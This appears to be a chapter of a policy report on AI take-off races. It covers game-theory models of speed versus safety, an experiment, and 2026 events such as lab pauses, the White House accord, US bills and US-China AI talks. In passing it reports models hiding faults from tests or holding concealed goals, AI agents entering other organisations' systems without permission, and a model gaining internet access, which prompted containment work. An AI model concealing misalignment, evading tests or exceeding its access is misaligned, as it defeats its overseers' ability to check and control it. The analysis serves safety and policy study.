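Suppose a thorough investigation takes three months. The chance that a fault survives depends on how many investigations fit into the take-off and how likely each one is to find it:

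| Length of take-off | Investigations | Fault survives if each has a 50% chance of finding it | Fault survives if each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 12 months | 4 | 6% | 41% |
| 6 months | 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 3 months | 1 | 50% | 80% |

If its investigations are fairly good, a developer has time to find almost any fault during a two-year take-off, but has an even chance of missing a given fault during a three-month one. After finding a fault, the developer must still correct it and check that the correction worked.

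The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each investigation has an independent chance of finding a fault. But if a model can hide a fault from one kind of test, repeating that test eight times is hardly better than running it once. In that case, more time helps only if researchers use it to invent different tests.

AI could also speed up the investigations. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts took weeks, and people could not have done it themselves. If checking sped up as much as the rest of AI research, a short take-off would leave time for as many investigations as a long one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to understand and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that a widening gap does not prove that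 control is inadequate, because safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with.

People still take part in building each new model and can notice odd behaviour. METR (2026) reviewed Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. But new models already come out faster than public investigations of old ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, more than seven weeks before it published its assessment of what Mythos 5 had done in AISI's test. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If models came out four times as often, four or five new ones would appear during an investigation of that length, and each might have helped to train the next.

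## Whether competition makes developers take more risk

A developer could give investigators more time by releasing new models less often. Take-off scenarios assume that competition prevents this. Economists have tried to work out when that assumption holds, mostly with mathematical models, and two researchers have tested a version of it on people playing a game for money.

### The trade-off between speed and safety

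*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model in which developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons for caution. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

Two equally able companies race for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. Each can build its AI carefully, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or hastily, with a 30% chance. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time. Each company can then expect the following:

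| | Against a careful rival | Against a hasty rival |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 45 | 18 |
| If it hurries | 56 | 35 |

Each company expects a higher payoff if it hurries, whatever its rival does. So both hurry, although if both were careful, each would expect 45 rather than 35 and the chance of catastrophe would be 10% rather than 30%. This happens even though both companies know the risks exactly and neither enjoys taking them.

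Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both companies to be hasty, but that depends on the numbers. If haste carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, a hasty company would have an expected payoff of only 16 against a careful rival and 10 against a hasty one, so both companies would be careful. Competition can therefore push developers towards risk under some conditions but not others.

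### Gan's model of a take-off

Gan made the most detailed attempt to quantify a take-off race. In it, three developers start with AI that automates coding and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which this transition takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Each developer divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Capability then grows as follows:

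Speed of progress = research productivity × √(computing power spent on research)

Productivity rises tenfold over the take-off because better AI helps more with research. The speed grows with the square root of computing power, so four times the computing power only doubles the speed.

A developer that halves the share of its computing power spent on research, from 50% to 25%, delays the end of the take-off by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1. Its total computing power still doubles every six months, and its research capacity grows with the square root of the computing power spent on research, so that capacity doubles every twelve months. The research it completes over T months is therefore proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1, which is about 1.83 for the full-speed take-off of 18 months. Halving the computing power spent on research divides capacity by √2, so completing the same research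 requires 1.83 × 1.41 ≈ 2.59 on the same scale. Solving 2^(T/12) − 1 = 2.59 gives T ≈ 22.1.

Meanwhile, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which reduces the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet:

Hazard = (danger from the current AI + danger from making it more capable) × e^(−safety knowledge)

The current AI poses a danger every month it exists. Making it more capable adds a danger that grows with the speed of progress, because nobody yet knows what the stronger system will be like. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds 1.03 to the stock of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. A slower developer therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge but spends more months exposed to dangerous systems, so delay helps only if the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the danger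 of the extra months.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole take-off, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets H to ln 4 (about 1.39), so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

Most of the danger comes at the end because, by assumption, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which developers at full speed cross in about the last three months. This implies a 29% chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months and a 65% chance in the last three if none has happened by then. A government that judged the danger by the first year of such a take-off would badly underestimate it.

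### Why each developer refuses to wait

In the model, half of the industry's eventual value goes to one winning company. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning but does not guarantee it, because customers can switch to a later product. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A company that is a year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

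Suppose one of the three companies considers a month's delay. The delay would reduce its expected value by 0.25% because later profits are worth less, and by another 2.5% because the company would be less likely to win the prize. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0275.

Suppose a month's delay by all three companies would cut the hazard by 0.06. A delay by one company would cut it by only a third of that, 0.02, because the other two systems would stay as dangerous as before. This is less than 0.0275, so each company refuses to wait. Yet if all three waited, nobody's chance of winning would change, and they would gain 6% in expected value and lose 0.25%.

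More generally, racing companies turn down a joint month of delay unless it would cut the hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for everyone, the threshold is just r, or 0.0025. Racing companies demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month.

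The prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. Most of the rest arises because a catastrophe would destroy all three companies' value, and each company ignores the two thirds of that loss that would fall on its rivals. All three also ignore the loss to everybody else. The common rule in this model ignores it too, because it maximises only the companies' joint profits, so a government that cared about the public would probably want developers to go even slower than under that rule.

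### What a common rule and one developer's restraint achieve

These are Gan's main results:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of take-off | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
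| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the unlimited common rule, developers nearly stop capability research, and AI improves mainly because the supply of chips grows. This cuts the risk from 75% to about 6%, but the take-off lasts almost six years. If the developers will accept only a year's delay, the risk is still close to 50%.

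Restraint by one developer reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one company cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. That is about 27% of the benefit of a common rule at the same share. This calculation partly supports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory would do little, although the reduction is not negligible.

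Spending more on safety reduces the risk, but racing developers use some of the benefit to go faster. If every developer must devote 25% of its computing power to safety, racing developers put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to change the pace little, because it covers safety audits and lets each company set its own speed.

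In the model, developers also slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so there is no prize for hurrying. Each company's research also advances every other company's AI, so a company can't make its own system slightly more dangerous without doing the same to all the others. In practice, companies would delay their papers or withhold their best ideas, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released. The calculation also leaves out misuse by criminals and terrorists, which worries many opponents of open models.

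The risk falls from 75% to 12% when speed no longer helps a company win. If the prize for winning stays but each developer counts the whole harm from its own research, the risk falls to 33%. The prize and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects, because a company that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed. Averaged over both orders of removing these two causes, the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

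### The assumptions behind the results

The numbers in the racing row are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the worked example, assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and set the value of a head start so that they would. The model therefore shows what else would follow if those figures were right, but it isn't evidence that developers race or of how dangerous a race would be.

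The conclusions depend on the assumed danger. If a full-speed take-off carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule still reduces that chance substantially, to 3.8%, but the prize accounts for only 44% of the difference on average.

The model cannot reproduce the assumed behaviour if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. Developers then want to spend more than half their computing power on research even when speed has no effect on the prize, because the risk is too small to outweigh their impatience for profit. Competition isn't needed to explain why they hurry. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5–10% chance of disaster. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed take-off, which ought to be more dangerous than AI in general, but someone who thinks 10% is about right for a take-off should put less weight on the race for a prize as an explanation for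 developers' haste.

The fit also fails if take-off lasts less than about 13 months. Packing the same total danger into fewer months makes each month more dangerous, which gives developers a separate reason to hurry through. With a nine-month take-off, a developer whose rivals spend half their computing power on research would do better either to almost stop or to go as fast as possible. This failure does not mean that a short take-off removes the pressure to race, because all three developers go as fast as possible if the value of a head start stays at its original level.

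The most important assumption is probably that safety research adds the same amount of knowledge each month, however weak the current AI is. If people learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If researchers learn little about dangerous models from weak ones, as Amodei thought in 2023, a common rule would probably help much less early in a take-off than the table suggests.

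Each developer in Gan's model also picks one research share and keeps it, even if a rival pulls ahead or a warning sign appears. Other economists have studied what happens when companies can respond to one another.

### When a shared danger stops a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their development speed at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of catastrophe while the more capable firm's AI is below the threshold. Above it, the risk grows with how far the AI exceeds it, and a catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

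They find that a low hazard leads to racing and a high one leads to pacing, where both firms advance exactly as fast as safety does. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The small example behaves the same way. With a 30% chance of catastrophe from haste, both companies hurry, and with an 80% chance both are careful. At 60%, each company does best by matching its rival. If its rival is careful, a company expects 45 from being careful and 32 from hurrying. If its rival hurries, it expects 18 from being careful and 20 from hurrying.

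In the intermediate range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of its rival. Both would prefer that they both slow down, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns only about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, but that is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

The boundaries between these ranges are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, firms always race when the hazard is below 0.5 and never both race at top speed when it is above 1. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. They fall because a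 firm that slows to match safety progress gives up less growth when safety research is faster.

Even when the hazard is high, the leader prefers to keep racing if AI is already far beyond the safety threshold when the danger becomes clear, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Secrecy can also undo restraint, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead when its rival sees its progress only after a delay. Pacing survives at intermediate hazards only if that delay is short enough, but at high hazards it survives any delay because the danger alone is enough to deter cheating.

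Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared danger does not deter anyone. Two states are about to deploy AI that surpasses people at everything, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, both suffer equally, whichever of them deployed it. Each state therefore compares

- going first: (chance of alignment × prize) − (chance of misalignment × cost of catastrophe) − cost of deployment
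- going second: −(chance of misalignment × cost of catastrophe)

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it has no effect on the choice. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would lose each state 100. Going first beats going second once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where rational states deploy AI that they expect to make them worse off. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the upper figure rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so the region grows and neither state has any more reason to wait. For the same reason, Tan expects that even a serious accident would not end the race.

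The result depends on what a state thinks will happen if it waits. In this comparison, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system straight away, so waiting doesn't make anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh, the leading firm can lower the danger by pausing, because the trailing firm has not yet built anything as dangerous. In Gan, each of the three developers can remove only its own system's third of the danger. The risk of a shared catastrophe restrains a developer to the extent that holding back makes the catastrophe less likely.

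This suggests that restraint is easiest early in a take-off, while a leader is clearly ahead, and hardest in the last weeks, when several developers could deploy dangerous systems. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a compatible result in 2025. They studied players who had not yet begun to race and found that cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed what the first mover stands to gain.

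Tan also shows how good intentions can make matters worse. Suppose that each state believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%. Each then believes that going first would also reduce the risk to the world. With the numbers above, that reduction is worth 10, which equals the cost of deployment, so each state would go first for any prize, however small. The argument that a more careful developer should lead is reasonable if that developer really is more careful, but two developers can each believe they are the more careful one, and both then move faster.

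### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), describes firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. This closely resembles the suicide region, although here it arises from the structure of the market.

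Giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but it raises the danger on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A government that restricted chips without knowing which case applied could therefore increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

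Gan also finds that more competitors mean more danger, with the risk rising from 53% for two developers to 81% for four. Those calculations assume that each additional developer brings its own computing power, while the total danger at any given research share stays the same. If each additional system instead adds its own danger, developers may slow down in response to a new competitor, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tries.

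Merging the American companies would therefore make a take-off safer in these models, but China would remain a competitor, and two developers are enough for a dangerous race.

### Three hundred people in a race

Companies may not behave like the perfectly rational players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

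Participants played in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. From the sixth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

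The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both were wrong. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% of the time at 60%. They also expected a separate test of people's appetite for risk to predict how they would play, but it did not.

The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. This fits the idea that a low enough risk encourages haste, but the comparison is weak because this group was added after the other two had finished playing, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group.

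The game's rules may explain why raising the maximum setback risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, because even a half-step lead wins the whole prize. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points unless a setback occurs. The risk of a setback is only 10% in the 90% group, so this strategy earns about 99 points on average there, and about 103 in the 60% group. People might respond more to risk in a market where a small lead brings only a small advantage.

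After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. In the main analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

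The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and 0.113). In simpler versions, players who were ahead took slightly more risk, but the difference was not significant. Fernández Domingos and Han stress that these patterns are exploratory and do not establish cause and effect.

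The copying result seems more useful for AI policy. If developers also copy their rivals, one company that drops a safety test may lead others to drop theirs, and visible caution may spread in the same way. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner who had taken the risks, so it resembled a product recall more than a loss of control over AI, which could harm everyone.

### What experts expect from competition

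Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates over several rounds. Each expert rated the severity of risks within their own field.

Those who rated competition among AI developers and states estimated, on average, a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. That put it among the most severe of 24 risks. Their estimate fell to 7% if practical, affordable countermeasures were adopted, one of the largest reductions in the study.

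Catastrophic harm here includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack or a financial crash could cause losses that large without any loss of control, so the 16.6% isn't comparable with Gan's 75%. The estimate also summarises opinions, which some of the same theories of racing have probably shaped. Han, who co-wrote the experiment, is one of the study's many contributors.

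The experts rated AI users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to most risks, and developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because of lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. Yet they held developers and governments most responsible for preventing harm. If they are right, the people who decide how fast to develop AI would suffer only part of the harm from a mistake, as the race models assume.

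### Companies that can lose their customers

None of these studies is based on observations of real AI companies choosing between speed and safety. The largest difference between the models and real companies is that a real company can also lose customers after an ordinary accident. In Gan's model, developers earn nothing from customers during the take-off, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms fear only a disaster that ruins both of them. When Cruise moved too fast with self-driving cars, it lost its licence while Waymo kept its own.

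A loss that falls only on the company responsible does not cancel out as a shared catastrophe can. In the small example with a 30% risk from haste, suppose that a company whose AI causes an accident also loses 60 in damages and lost business. A company facing a careful rival now expects 42 from being careful and 41.6 from hurrying, so mutual caution becomes narrowly stable. Mutual haste is also stable, and ruling it out would take a loss of more than about 131, which exceeds the prize.

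Companies rarely face losses that large, since bankruptcy limits what they can pay. Tan proposes requiring developers to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice each side's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan admits no company or government could raise, but a smaller one would still encourage some delay. Sharing the prize would also help. With the earlier figures, guaranteeing the loser 40% would remove the suicide region.

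Customers can punish only the failures they notice, so they put little pressure on developers to look for hidden goals in their AI. Competition could therefore make AI more reliable in everyday use while leaving developers too little time to check for concealed misalignment. A developer's good record on ordinary accidents is thus weak evidence that it would not rush near the end of a take-off.

Gray Swan's cheating rates were lowest for two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits this mixed evidence. Perhaps customers reward reliability, or companies that are behind cut more corners, as some participants in the experiment seemed to. A single table of results can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't measure how long any company spent looking for hidden goals.

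Governments racing for military advantage have no customers to lose. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the firms in their model can observe each other's progress, at least after a delay, whereas armed forces try to keep theirs secret.

Developers could provide better evidence by each publishing how long they planned to test a model, how long they actually tested it, and why any dates changed. Outsiders could then check whether tests get shorter when a rival is about to release something, and whether a company that is far ahead tests for longer, as the careful-leader argument requires.

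## Whether companies and governments can agree to slow down

The British Take-Off scenario has the lowest cooperation score because nobody in it will risk falling behind by slowing down. In 2026, real companies and governments faced milder versions of the same choice. Some stopped work for a few days or agreed to share warnings, but none accepted a lasting limit on how fast they develop AI.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

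In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It expects a pause by one laboratory to achieve much less than a coordinated one, because rivals would keep developing AI.

Gan's race model gives some support to this reasoning. If one of three companies cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. If all three do so, it falls to 40%. But rivals might respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. In the model, they slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company keeps whether it wins or not, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main case the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small change in the assumptions could lead rivals either to slow down or to speed up.

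A promise to pause is also hard to keep. Once a company has slowed to the pace that would suit the whole industry, it can gain by speeding up again, so it is most tempted to break the promise when the promise starts to constrain it. But dropping the promise also has a downside. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the danger is moderate, firms may race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other. A public promise gives rivals some reason to expect restraint, and withdrawing it removes that reason.

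On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. According to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

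Some signatories are safety researchers and others are accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They are unlikely to agree on whether Anthropic should pause, so the statement is better read as a charge of inconsistency than as support for a particular remedy. The charge has some force, but a company that would prefer everyone to slow down, and expects nobody else to, would behave in much the same way.

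### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Its models had already caused problems outside the company that summer. In June, one entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed any patient records.

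The second pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by the company in November, describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test whether they can get out. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires safety cases, as well as a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

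In Gan's model, an eleven-day delay like the September pause would cut a racing company's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 32.7%. Together with the later arrival of profits, this amounts to a loss of about 1%, before counting any gain in safety. For a delay this short, the lower risk of catastrophe would roughly offset the loss. The actual commercial loss may have been smaller, since staff could work on other things during the pause.

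A company that had just discovered a hole in its containment could easily think this worthwhile, even if it cared only about winning. The pauses therefore refute the claim that a leading developer cannot risk stopping at all, but companies could pause like this and still be racing. A pause that used up most of a company's lead would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

The reason for the pause was also unusually clear. OpenAI could see that the model had reached the internet, and it could cut the connection and test the repair. If its staff had only suspected a hidden goal, as the safety team does in *AI 2027*, they would have had no obvious repair to make or date to restart. Some of the new equipment would still help then, because a company that can halt its models in seconds has one less practical excuse for letting them run.

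### The White House accord

The largest agreement among companies so far covers safety procedures. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

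1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

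The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Gan expects the accord to have little effect on the pace, because every company still gains as much by arriving early. In the model, if better audits made safety research 25% more productive and nobody changed pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing companies raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, racing cancels up to a third of the reduction in risk.

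Making the four layers law would not change this, because companies would still choose their own speed. They would not keep a voluntary promise about speed, for the same reason that a single company does not keep a promise to pause.

Supporters defend the accord on other grounds. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, in Open Magazine, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. It also reports that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force, a possibility the accord's text leaves open. Public confidence is a reasonable argument for audits, and Gan's model can't show how good they are because it does not include monitoring or oversight. An auditor who found a misconfigured test environment before a model escaped from it would reduce the danger directly. But the accord does not require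 companies to publish audit results, so the public may have to trust the technology without seeing them.

If the six companies went further and tried to agree on a speed limit at one of their regular meetings, they might run into competition law, under which agreements between rivals to hold back their products are suspect. The US Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and joint standards, so Gan thinks companies could argue that a safety standard or a limit on research differs from an agreement on prices or output. Gan does not claim that exempting such agreements would be harmless. If a law set the limit, the companies would not have to negotiate it among themselves.

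### Three proposals before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What sets it apart |
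|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

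Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government explicit power over the pace of progress. Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, protects customers and the public from dangerous products. But during a take-off, a company gets much of a model's value before release, by using it to build the next one. A rule that applies only at release does little to limit that use, though evaluators inside the company might at least see it.

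Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The full-speed take-off in the AI Futures Project's example also lasts 18 months, so if Congress passed the act when such a take-off began, most of the measures would come into force only when it ended. This delay is normal for a new regulator, which has to hire experts and write rules, and it is a good argument for passing a law before anyone is sure it is needed.

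The executive branch has so far preferred voluntary checks. Earlier in 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developers choose to take part. Newsday (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge. No American company would lose its place in the market by waiting a month if all of them took part, but a company that took part alone would fall behind.

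### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI in 2026 and agreed on more than many people expected. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's aim was fairly narrow at that point. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes him as wanting a protocol on best practices that would keep AI models away from "nonstate actors".

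By September, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit (Atlantic Council, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI just before the summit, as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). They discussed a system for warning each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists general mistrust and American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles.

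Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough, but some experts thought the working groups were important because they might stop a problem from escalating.

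By mid-November, neither government had still said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This worry is realistic, since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems this year without anyone telling them to.

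Political leaders moved both toward and away from cooperation. Within a week of the Washington summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Three days later, the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told the summit there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate and keep the technology under human control. China's official account of the meeting says that Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism.

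The meeting did produce one principle. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The word "major" leaves unclear whether AI could act autonomously in smaller actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Outsiders would find it difficult to check compliance, and an officer who approves whatever the system recommends would technically comply.

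Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their governments cooperate more than those in the British Take-Off story, which treat even a small lead as a threat to survival. But their 2026 agreements cover only warnings, talks and the use of weapons, and neither government accepted any limit on how quickly its developers improve AI. The United States and the Soviet Union also had crisis contacts during the Cold War but kept building missiles.

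### Why rivals who prefer restraint may not agree

Two rivals who would both be better off slowing down may still race, as in the earlier example of two companies competing for a prize worth 100. How sure must a company be that its rival will be careful before it pays to be careful too? The answer depends on how dangerous haste is:

| Chance of catastrophe if the winner hurried | How sure a company must be of its rival's restraint |
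|---|---|
| 30% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 45% | 90% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 80% | It pays to be careful whatever the rival does |

In the middle rows, the main obstacle to an agreement between the companies is a lack of trust. A fairly small increase in the risk they see in haste, from 45% to 60%, reduces the trust they need from near certainty to almost none. Evidence about misalignment could therefore help them agree more than diplomacy would, if both sides believed it. Two governments that judge the danger differently may be unable to agree at all. If one thinks haste carries a 30% risk and the other thinks 60%, the first will want to hurry even if it trusts the second completely.

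In the top row, trust does not help, and the companies need a penalty for cheating. No court can fine a superpower, so the most likely penalty is that the other side speeds up too. In the example, a company expects 45 if it keeps the agreement, 56 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 35 if it cheats and its rival finds out in time and also speeds up. Cheating becomes worse than keeping the agreement once the chance of timely discovery exceeds 52%. With these numbers, inspectors would not have to be perfect, but discovering cheating in time is demanding, because discovery does not help anyone after the cheater has won.

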